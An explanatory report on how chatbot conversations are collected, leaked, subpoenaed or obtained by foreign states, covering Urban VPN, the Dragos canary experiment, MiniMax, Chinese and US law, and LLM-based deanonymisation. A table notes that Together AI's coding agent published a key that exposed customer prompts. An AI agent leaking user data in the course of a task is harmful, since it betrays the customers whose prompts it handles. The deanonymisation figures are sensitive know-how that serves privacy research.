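In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with about 6 million users, was copying conversations from ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The extension's publisher had added the function in an update that July, and browsers normally install such updates automatically. When someone opened a chatbot, the extension inserted a script that intercepted data passing between the page and the provider's server. The extension then sent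 the prompts, replies and timestamps to Urban VPN's servers.

The copying continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by disabling or removing the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher, for a total of more than 8 million users. Google had given Urban VPN a "Featured" badge, and the extension advertised a tool that warned people about putting personal information into chatbots.

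Urban VPN disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected prompts and replies and shared data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker, which used it to produce commercial insights. But the extension's page in Google's store said that the developer did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. Few people also reread a privacy policy after an automatic update.

The security company OX reported the same month that two other browser extensions, which imitated a legitimate AI assistant and had about 900,000 users between them, were sending ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an attacker's server every 30 minutes. Yash Vekaria, who led a separate study of AI browser assistants, says in UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* that extension stores do not vet such products strictly. People who use only a chatbot's phone app avoid the risk from extensions.

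### What marketers buy

Companies want to know what people ask chatbots about their products. Search engines have long told advertisers roughly how often people search for a phrase, but chatbot companies offer no equally detailed public figures. Many marketing tools instead send a chatbot invented questions and count how often it recommends the client's brand. This doesn't show what customers actually ask, so there is a market for real prompts.

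The prompts come from extensions and from panels of people who let software record their browsing. Profound, an American marketing company, sells Prompt Volumes, which estimates how often people raise a subject with chatbots. It says it licenses the data from opt-in panels. Similarweb, which sells estimates of website traffic, says in its privacy policy that it may collect the prompts and files people submit to AI tools, as well as the replies.

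The buyers are mostly brands and the agencies that advise them. In late 2025, Profound and its competitor Semrush both advertised basic plans at about $99 a month, with custom prices for large companies. The plans provided brand tracking and estimates, not copies of conversations. Data suppliers usually negotiate the price of raw prompts privately, so there is no reliable market price for a transcript.

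A shoe company could learn from such a product that people returning to running often ask about sore knees, without learning anything about the nurse. But someone has to collect and store the original text to produce that finding.

### Courts and police

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and much of the API, but not Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

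The newspaper and the other plaintiffs also wanted to search the logs for replies that reproduced their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only those that matched search terms, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

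The sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts may examine it, and they may not use it for anything else, so the disclosure is much more limited than a public leak. Stein considered the sample size, the removal of identifying details and these restrictions sufficient to protect users. But, as with training data, the remaining details may still identify someone. These users were not parties to the case, and most had no practical way to object.

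Police requests concern far fewer people but identify them by name. In the United States, OpenAI requires a search warrant before it discloses the content of conversations, while a subpoena can be enough for basic account details. It reported 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts. At that scale an ordinary user was very unlikely to be affected, though the number has probably grown since.

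In 2025, American investigators used ChatGPT prompts to look for an unknown man suspected of running child-abuse websites. He had told an undercover agent about some harmless questions he had asked ChatGPT, and the investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to find the account he had used and provide its details. They eventually identified him by other means, but the case shows that police can start with a known prompt and work back to its author.

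OpenAI may also contact the police without a request if its reviewers believe a user is about to cause someone serious physical harm. Conversations with a chatbot generally don't have the confidentiality of those with a doctor or lawyer, though people sometimes assume they do. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case.

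### Storage left open

Conversations can become public without a theft or a court order. In July 2026, at least 200 shared Claude chats appeared in Google searches, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. The users had created links so other people could read the chats, and presumably had not expected a search engine to list them.

The largest known exposures have involved smaller companies that sell access to other firms' models. One such company's app, Chat & Ask AI, is described in Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) as a "wrapper", an app that passes users' questions to models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Early in 2026 a security researcher found that almost anyone could access the app's database by registering as an authenticated user. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users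 Private Conversations* reports that the database held 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including questions about suicide. The researcher analysed a sample of a million messages.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found a similar weakness at 302.ai, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that an unprotected storage area contained 17.6 million files. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher number. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files included business documents and more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information.

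If each log was a single file, chats made up less than 1% of the files, so the 22.7 terabytes are a poor guide to how many conversations were exposed. Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied the data. Strangers have used secrets from prompts in other cases. The security company Dragos found this by planting traceable passwords and links in about two million prompts, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The 302.ai files also included customer-support logs about sex dolls. Those customers may never have heard of 302.ai, and would have had no reason to ask it to delete anything.

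## How a foreign state could obtain conversations, and what has been observed

A government can obtain foreigners' conversations by exploiting careless storage, as any thief can, but it also has powers that thieves lack. It can order a provider to hand over transcripts, or get them through the company's owners or staff. It can also intercept the data, hack the servers or buy from data brokers. No single defence works against all of these methods. For example, encrypting a message on its way to the server does not protect it from a legal order to the provider.

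### Orders, insiders, hackers and purchases

A legal order is usually the easiest way for a state to obtain conversations, because the provider already holds the text in readable form, sorted by account. The order works if the state can punish the company or its staff for refusing, which generally means the company has offices, employees or servers in the country.

Control through owners or staff is harder to see from outside. The app and web privacy policy of MiniMax (2025), a Shanghai AI company, names Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. as the responsible party. Private companies in Singapore usually have names ending in "Pte. Ltd.", so users appear to have an agreement with a Singapore firm. They cannot tell from this which engineers can open the database or who can instruct those engineers.

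A state can also recruit employees of a company it does not control. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, had looked up thousands of accounts for the Saudi government. A chatbot company's support and safety staff have similar access to users' accounts.

Because chatbot traffic is encrypted, a spy who intercepts it learns little, and stealing a password is often simpler. In 2023, the security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices for sale on criminal markets. Anyone who bought a working login could have read all the account's saved conversations without breaking into OpenAI's servers.

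That trade overlaps with lawful purchase. The publisher of Urban VPN, described earlier, passed copied conversations to an affiliated data broker, and a foreign intelligence service could approach such a broker through a front company. In 2023 the US Director of National Intelligence released a report acknowledging that American agencies buy large amounts of commercial data. No public case shows a government buying chatbot transcripts, though a purchase through a front company would leave few traces.

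### What Chinese law requires

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies may ask for this help, and people who obstruct them risk up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when these agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. That law calls for strict approval procedures, but the approval comes from within the state, and no independent judge has to sign the order.

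Legal scholars disagree about how much the intelligence law added. Murray Scot Tanner argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that it turned a duty to help defend the state against spies into a duty to help the state spy. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, gave American regulators a narrower reading from the law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not let the government order companies to plant secret access in their equipment, and that the duties do not extend to subsidiaries abroad.

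Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2019 that a company in China has no realistic way to refuse the authorities, whatever the written law allows. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School reached a similar conclusion in 2024. He considers the legal duty to cooperate vaguer and weaker than foreign politicians assume, but thinks the wording matters little because the ruling party can put pressure on a firm without relying on the law.

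So the narrow reading is less reassuring for users than it seems. Even if the law does not bind a subsidiary in Singapore, it binds the parent company's engineers in Shanghai, who may have access to the same servers.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI also give chatbot users some protection. Article 11 bars providers from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user or unlawfully giving users' records to others, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and because Article 11 bars only unlawful disclosure, providers could still give records to state agencies under other laws.

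None of this shows that Chinese officials have demanded foreigners' chats. There is no public record of such an order, but a company that received one would have to keep it secret.

### What American law allows

Most of the largest chatbots are American, so the US government is more likely than the Chinese government to be able to obtain a European's transcripts. Europeans worry mainly about two US laws, one for criminal investigations and the other for intelligence.

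The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. American authorities could therefore still obtain the chats of a German company that stores them in Frankfurt, if an American firm runs the service. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French public data without French consent, but said that this had never happened.

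The act kept existing safeguards, including the requirement that investigators get a search warrant for the content of conversations. The provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow a request that conflicts with foreign law. Such conflicts are likely in Europe, because the GDPR does not normally recognise a foreign court's order unless it rests on an international agreement.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) comes closer to what Europeans fear from China. It lets American agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling data, normally once a year, but no judge approves each target. The government then sends providers its targets' identifiers, such as email addresses. It reported about 290,000 targets in 2024, without separating chatbots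 from other services. A company that processes and stores text for the public very probably counts as a provider under the statute.

In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 until April 2026 and widened the definition of a provider. Surveillance that the court has already approved may continue past the expiry date until that approval runs out.

Europeans have some protection under a 2022 presidential order, which limits American surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a review court that can hear their complaints. The EU's General Court relied on these safeguards in September 2025 when it rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe to the current agreement on transatlantic data transfers. Latombe appealed. However, a president can change such an order without Congress. In January 2025 the Trump administration also dismissed three members of the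 board that oversees intelligence programmes, which left the board unable to take formal decisions.

American companies can challenge an order in court, as some have, and they publish counts of the demands they receive. A Chinese provider offers users neither protection. But the other American safeguards are procedures that a German engineer of interest to the National Security Agency will never see applied.

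### What the DeepSeek evidence proves

DeepSeek became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States in January 2025, and researchers and regulators examined it closely over the next few months. Their findings prove different things, though people often list them together as evidence of spying.

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores personal data in China. This puts the transcripts of anyone who uses its app or website within reach of the laws described above. This does not apply to people who download a DeepSeek model and run it themselves.

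In February 2025 the Canadian security company Feroot reported that DeepSeek's web login page contained heavily disguised code that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that American regulators had barred from the US market. Two outside experts confirmed for the Associated Press that the code was there. Tests of logins in North America detected no data going to China Mobile, but the experts could not rule it out for other users. The code may have been there only to check Chinese phone numbers, which many Chinese sites do through the phone companies. The code proves a technical connection to a state-owned company, but not that the company received anyone's chats.

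In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. While it was open, any government, or anyone else who found it, could have copied the conversations. The exposure proves that DeepSeek's security was poor, but it isn't evidence of whether the company cooperates with Beijing.

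In April 2025, South Korea's data protection regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, along with device and network information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of ByteDance, without users' consent. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending prompts on 10 April. The regulator told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed. The transfer gave the Chinese authorities a second company from which they could request the text, though the regulator's finding does not show that they did so.

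Later measurements suggest that such connections are common among Chinese chatbots. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, summarises a 2026 study in which DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao sent usage logs to the same network, and DeepSeek and Doubao shared a monitoring address. Lantern describes the network's owner, Zhejiang Taobao Network, as a ByteDance subsidiary, but Taobao belongs to ByteDance's rival Alibaba. A shared address could just mean that both chatbots rent the same commercial logging service. The logs included user and session numbers and language settings. Only Baidu's chatbot sent the full question, as part of a check that the user was human.

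### Two million prompts with fake secrets

All of this evidence concerns where text is stored or sent. The security company Dragos tried to find out who reads it. From July to November 2026, it sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canaries, unique fake secrets whose later use would prove that a person or program had read the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) announced the results on 19 November.

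KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the canaries included web links, server names, passwords and keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys were real, but the accounts were empty and recorded every login. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could tell which request had leaked and which model, router and privacy setting it had used.

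Dragos also mapped the companies between the customer and the model. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages. Each router along the way wrapped the next one's error message in its own, so the layers showed the order of the companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred passed through a system it could not identify.

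Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, an attacker copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider during several short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before a model processed them, so Dragos believes the attacker was copying traffic at the entrance to the provider's system. An attacker there can copy a prompt before any rule about storing it applies. The other two thefts included requests marked for zero data retention.

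The thieves tried some keys within hours. They searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add their own users and switch on AI models at the account holder's expense. They almost certainly also copied the real customers' requests that the providers were handling at the time, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

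Other strangers could read requests without breaking in. One marketplace for AI computing sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers offered models cheaply, then logged and read the requests they received. KBY Technologies describes a person in France, on a home internet connection, who took passwords from two prompts and entered them by hand to try to get into Dragos's test servers. A separate routing service had been sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. Its operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

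VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports the same behavior in an earlier experiment, in which 17 free routers used AWS keys that researchers had planted in their traffic. If the nurse's small health app bought its answers from the cheapest source, her messages about knee pain could pass through several companies that run such routers.

### Links that a Chinese lab opened

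The finding most relevant to foreign states concerns a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name in its report. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. They opened the links from about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. That share was at least as high as for prompts in general, but should have been close to zero if the lab had honoured these settings.

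Prompts sent to US companies that resell the lab's models sometimes set off the same link-opening system. These companies can run the models on their own machines, but they may also forward requests to the lab.

In one case, people also opened a link. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy. KBY Technologies concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt, but a saved list of links would also have given someone the link.

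The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, states that Dragos identified the lab as MiniMax, and calls the channel a "ByteDance Feishu" chat. ByteDance makes Feishu, but many other companies use it, so the app does not show where the six people worked. Dragos noticed traffic from the Moscow region connected to the links, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them. After the automatic link-opening stopped on 22 October, someone tried to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts to MiniMax.

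MiniMax published an explanatory notice on 24 November, summarised by anoni.net. A security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, saved the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of the requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax has deleted the saved links and switched the system off on the forwarding routes it has identified. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties. The News International says MiniMax admitted a data breach, which goes further than the notice does.

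The explanation is plausible for most of what Dragos saw, because security software often opens links to check for malicious pages. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts. That delay is odd, but a system that processes its logs in batches could be that slow.

It explains less about the Feishu chat and the attempts to download code, and MiniMax had not commented on either. The chat could have an innocent explanation if engineers looking into Dragos's complaint searched their logs for the eight characters, found the whole link and shared it with colleagues. Even so, the company would have had the link more than three weeks after answering the request. MiniMax itself said its systems stored parts of prompts that customers had been told nobody would store.

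### What the companies did next

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the router had removed three providers and taken 125 endpoints off its list of services eligible for zero data retention. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. Researchers had flagged some of the 125, and OpenRouter removed the rest as a precaution. It said it had notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

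Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three providers, and they may not be the same three. But some companies have come forward, and Cornelißen (2026) collects their accounts in *Dragos*.

| Company | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a key to stored prompt samples, and an outsider downloaded them. | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on four days in June and July |
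| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing. | DeepSeek V4 Flash through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent more MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service than customers expected. | Some MiniMax requests, with no dates given |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the samples stolen from Together AI included five decoy secrets planted by security researchers. Together AI is therefore probably one of Dragos's three. The company had collected the samples for routine software testing. It has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts. Another host, Atlas Cloud, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

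Dragos sells security services and benefits from alarming results, so these admissions matter. Together AI, Phala and MiniMax had an incentive to dispute the findings, but each confirmed a failure of its own.

### What the experiment cannot show

The published results do not show that a government was involved. Trying to run AI models on someone else's account is typical of criminals who resell computing power, though a spy might do it as cover. From 1 November one attacker also used ARTEX, an AI-driven program for testing computer defences. Cornelißen notes that ARTEX appeared in an earlier espionage case known as Vapor Panda, but different groups can use the same tool. Network addresses are also weak evidence, because an attacker can rent a server in almost any country, and six people opening a link in Beijing and Shanghai could be engineers at work.

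The method is also badly suited to catching spies, because a canary gives a signal only when someone uses it. An intelligence officer who read the nurse's question about her debts would have no reason to click on a link or try a password, so a state could have copied all two million prompts without Dragos noticing. The experiment therefore gives only a minimum for how often outsiders read prompts, and it may greatly undercount careful readers.

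The results also do not give a rate for ordinary users. Dragos tested privacy settings for programming access, and many of its prompts went through routers and resellers. A person who types directly into ChatGPT or Claude sends the message through fewer companies. Still, Cornelißen reports that in the tests one large American provider opened a secret link more than two months after receiving it in a single request to its search service.

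### Testing the promise of zero retention

Customers have mostly had to accept claims of zero data retention without proof. OpenRouter now plans to run canary tests continuously to check whether providers forward requests to others. It also plans to require evidence before it restores the zero-data-retention label to any of the 125 endpoints.

Such tests can catch a provider that misuses many prompts, and simple probability shows how many canaries they need. If someone uses the secrets from a share f of all prompts, chosen at random, the chance that n canaries all stay silent is:

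P(no alarm) = (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 0.05, so a tester who sends 300 canaries and detects nothing can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of prompts are being misused in a detectable way. The formula does not hold if the theft happens in bursts. The largest breach in the Dragos experiment took everything for short periods, and 300 canaries sent on a quiet day would have missed it. This is a good reason to test continuously, with a few canaries at a time.

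For now, programmers who use OpenRouter can require endpoints with zero data retention and exclude providers that may store data. Anoni.net points out that switching off training in the account settings excludes only providers that train on prompts. All these settings rely on providers to report their data practices honestly.

### Hardware that keeps the operator out

A stronger approach is to make the text unreadable to the company that runs the server. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory while a program runs there. The machine's owner can switch this area off but should not be able to read the data inside.

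The user's device first requests proof of what software the server is running. The server's processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version that outside experts have inspected. If the fingerprints match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it. Apple uses such a system, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and publishes the server software so researchers can examine it.

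This would address several of the failures that Dragos found. A reseller could forward the encrypted prompt but not read it, and a provider that received a legal order would have no readable copy to hand over. A government could still order the company to install different software, but that would change the fingerprint, and devices that check it would refuse to connect. The protection fails if a router decrypts the prompt to decide where to send it.

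The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals lack but a state could get by sending officers into the data centre. The technology is therefore weakest against the kind of attacker that governments worry about most. A more ordinary problem is incomplete setup. Phala, a company that specialises in hardware-protected computing, put a server into service without all its protections, and an attacker read requests on it.

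Running an open-weight model at home or in the office avoids the outside server, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. Dragos considers this worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, also has a cloud mode that sends prompts to outside servers, so users have to check which mode they are using.

Protected hardware also secures a prompt only while it is being processed. Training, saved history and advertising based on past chats normally require a consumer chatbot company to keep text that its systems can read later, and a government with power over the company can demand whatever text it keeps.

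## What a state could do with citizens' conversations

The common warning that foreign chatbots give a rival state leverage over citizens combines at least five claims about how the state could use transcripts, and these uses require different kinds of access. For example, a state could benefit from source code in an anonymous prompt, but to blackmail a user it would need to know who that user is.

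### Five uses and the access they need

| Use | Access the state needs | What the nurse's conversation offers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people with secrets or debts | Readable text that it can trace to a person | Her pay, her card debts and the $9,000 loan |
| Identifying people in sensitive jobs | Text or connection data from many accounts | Her night shifts and the naval base's network address |
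| Stealing business and technical information | Readable text, with or without names | Little, unless she pastes in the clinic's staff rota |
| Reading public mood | A large sample, without names | One more question about debt from a military town |
| Tailoring persuasion | A profile and a way to reach the person | A reason to send her an offer of cheap credit |

American security-clearance rules treat heavy debts as a warning sign, because someone short of money may be tempted to sell secrets. The nurse's loan is too ordinary for blackmail, but a recruiter might infer from it that she would welcome paid work. A hidden affair or addiction would be more useful to a blackmailer. The Strategist's *South Korea has acted decisively on DeepSeek. Other countries must stop hesitating* argues that Chinese agencies could combine DeepSeek's data with other stolen records to profile officials, journalists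 and dissidents, and blackmail some of them. Experiments support the claim about profiling, but the claim about blackmail rests only on what the agencies would be able to do.

Such profiles may become useful years later. Elizabeth Prelogar, who defended the law against TikTok in court for the US government, argued that some of the app's teenage users would one day join the military, according to Kazemi's *SCOTUS Upholds TikTok Ban*.

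A state may need only a network address to find people in sensitive jobs, but the conversation matters more when someone connects from home. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, points out that people with security clearances cannot discuss their work with friends and may confide in an AI companion instead. It found no sign that the popular companion apps exploit this, but warns that a malicious imitation could operate unnoticed among the many small apps and ask users what they do for a living.

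The claim about business and technical secrets has the strongest evidence. Fortune (2025) quotes Tsarynny of Feroot, the company that examined DeepSeek's login page, saying that queries can include "highly personal and sensitive business information". Feroot sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. But strangers did use secrets from prompts in the Dragos experiment, though nobody has linked those strangers to a government.

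Gauging public mood from chatbot conversations is technically easy. OpenAI's researchers have already used automated tools to sort a large sample of conversations by subject, and a foreign government could do the same to see whether worries about debt or war were growing in a region. But the users of one chatbot are not a cross-section of the public, and governments can already read polls and social media. The claim that a government might use conversations this way is based only on technical capability.

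To persuade someone with tailored messages, a state needs a way to reach them as well as a profile of them. It could send the nurse a message from a fake lender, or change the answers of a chatbot it controls. The e-book experiment described earlier is evidence that a chatbot can influence choices, but it did not test whether a record of someone's past chats would increase the effect. A state that controls a chatbot's answers may therefore have little need for such records.

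### What a model can infer from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight characteristics, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 guessed that one writer lived in Melbourne from a complaint about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three was right up to 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

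The researchers checked the guesses against their own reading of the profiles because they had no survey answers to use. They could identify 1,184 of a possible 4,160 characteristics, so the 85% covers only traits that a careful human reader could also detect.

A newer experiment avoids this problem by starting from known facts. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had Claude play each person in a conversation with a support chatbot. Claude was told to treat personal information as private. A separate model then tried to infer 21 characteristics from the conversation alone. Its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time, but it could recover only 33% to 41% of each profile. Longer conversations did not reveal noticeably more than short ones.

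All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. This is less surprising given that the simulated users had come to talk about how they felt, and two thirds of the profiles belonged to people with moderate or serious distress. Real users may also be more or less guarded than Claude's imitation of them. The two tests used different texts and characteristics, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that models have become worse since 2023.

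When Zaman and Garimella's model correctly identified someone's country or gender from their donated ChatGPT history, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. But it placed about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, partly because it associated fluent English and technical skill with the West. An intelligence service using such a model to find Americans in unlabelled logs would therefore also pick up some Pakistani software developers.

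### From a profile to a name

A state that gets transcripts from the provider will usually get the account details too. If it has only anonymised logs, or traffic copied from a router, it has to work out who wrote the messages. Identifying each person used to take a skilled investigator hours.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent with web search that identified people from their online posts for $1 to $4 each. The test covered 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised these users' posts and removed the details that directly identified them. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users were not trying to hide, so most anonymous writers would be harder to identify.

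Wen and Li ran a larger test in October, reported in *AgentDoxx* (2026). They generated 822 interviews about work, based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The five best model setups identified 47% to 48% of the people, taking an average of between 41 seconds and about four minutes per person. Six of the stronger setups were each right at least 89% of the time when they reported high confidence in a name, so a state could automatically discard the uncertain guesses.

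Two of the five best setups used open-weight models, so a state could run the search on its own machines, where no provider could refuse the request. Standard anonymisation gave limited protection. In a sample of 143 people whom at least one model had identified before masking, at least one model still identified 85.3% after software masked names, places and organisations. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years.

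The success rate was much lower for a broader group. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real, anonymised interviews that Anthropic had conducted with professionals, and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), though they may have missed some because they had no list of the true names. The nurse would probably be safe from such a search if she had no public profile, but a few details from her chats might be enough to identify her if she posted her race times online and named the base hospital as her employer.

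Naming the person who wrote one message links that person to every other message in the same history. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 search histories that AOL, an American internet company, had released in 2006. They chose histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence, which linked each of them to their searches about illness, debt or family trouble.

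A state might also hold someone's named chats from one source and anonymous prompts from another. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could link the two by comparing their content and style. The software was set to wrongly match no more than 10% of people who were not in the named collection. It linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, but for no more than about 10% of general ChatGPT users. Programmers' chats are probably easier to link because programmers return to the same projects more often. Rewriting the prompts to disguise who wrote them made almost no difference.

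### Searching a million users for a thousand

Lermen and colleagues warn that when very few people in a search have a true match, most guesses are likely to be wrong. Suppose a foreign chatbot has a million American users, 1,000 of whom have security clearances, and a classifier scans everyone's transcripts to flag the people who seem to have one. It flags 95% of the people with clearances (its sensitivity) and passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

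correct flags = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

wrong flags = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

share of flags that are correct = 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

Only about 9% of the flagged people have a clearance. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of people without one, but they outnumber the cleared employees by 999 to 1. A flag is therefore weak evidence that someone has a clearance. The nurse could easily be flagged because she works at a naval base, even if she has never handled a secret.

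The list is still useful to an intelligence service that can investigate further. It narrows a million users to 10,940 and leaves out only 50 of the people with clearances. About one person in 12 on the list has a clearance, compared with one in 1,000 among all users. At $1 to $4 a person, an agent could investigate everyone on the list for about $11,000 to $44,000, compared with $1 million to $4 million for all users.

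A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 903 correct names and 100 wrong ones, so 90% would be correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the agency reread the same chats, it would probably repeat many of those mistakes, so it would need other evidence, such as employment records or social media.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed specificity. At 90%, which corresponds to the rate of wrong matches that Pham and colleagues allowed, the classifier would wrongly flag 99,900 people, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The experiments above measured other traits, and most of their results fall well short of 99%. An innocent person could lose a visa over a wrong flag that costs the agency a few dollars.

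### The data argument in TikTok v. Garland

A 2024 American law barred companies from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of it. TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case. All nine justices agreed with the result.

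The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then found that the government's wish to keep Americans' data from China had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Court held that protecting the data of 170 million users was an important interest, and that the law was narrow enough because TikTok could continue under a different owner.

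TikTok had argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court answered that judges should largely defer to Congress's predictions about national security. It also held that the government did not have to show that China had already used its influence over ByteDance to get the data, as long as the fear that it would do so was a reasonable inference from the evidence. The ruling is therefore not a finding that China had spied on TikTok's users. The Court rejected the objection that other apps collected just as much data, saying that Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

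Much of this reasoning would apply to a Chinese chatbot. The Court relied on Chinese laws that can compel companies to surrender data, and those laws also cover DeepSeek. It listed private messages and phone contacts among the data at stake, and a chatbot may hold both contacts and more candid text. Justice Neil Gorsuch added in a separate opinion that warning users would not protect people who appear in their contact lists without consenting. A warning would also not protect a colleague whom the nurse mentions to a chatbot.

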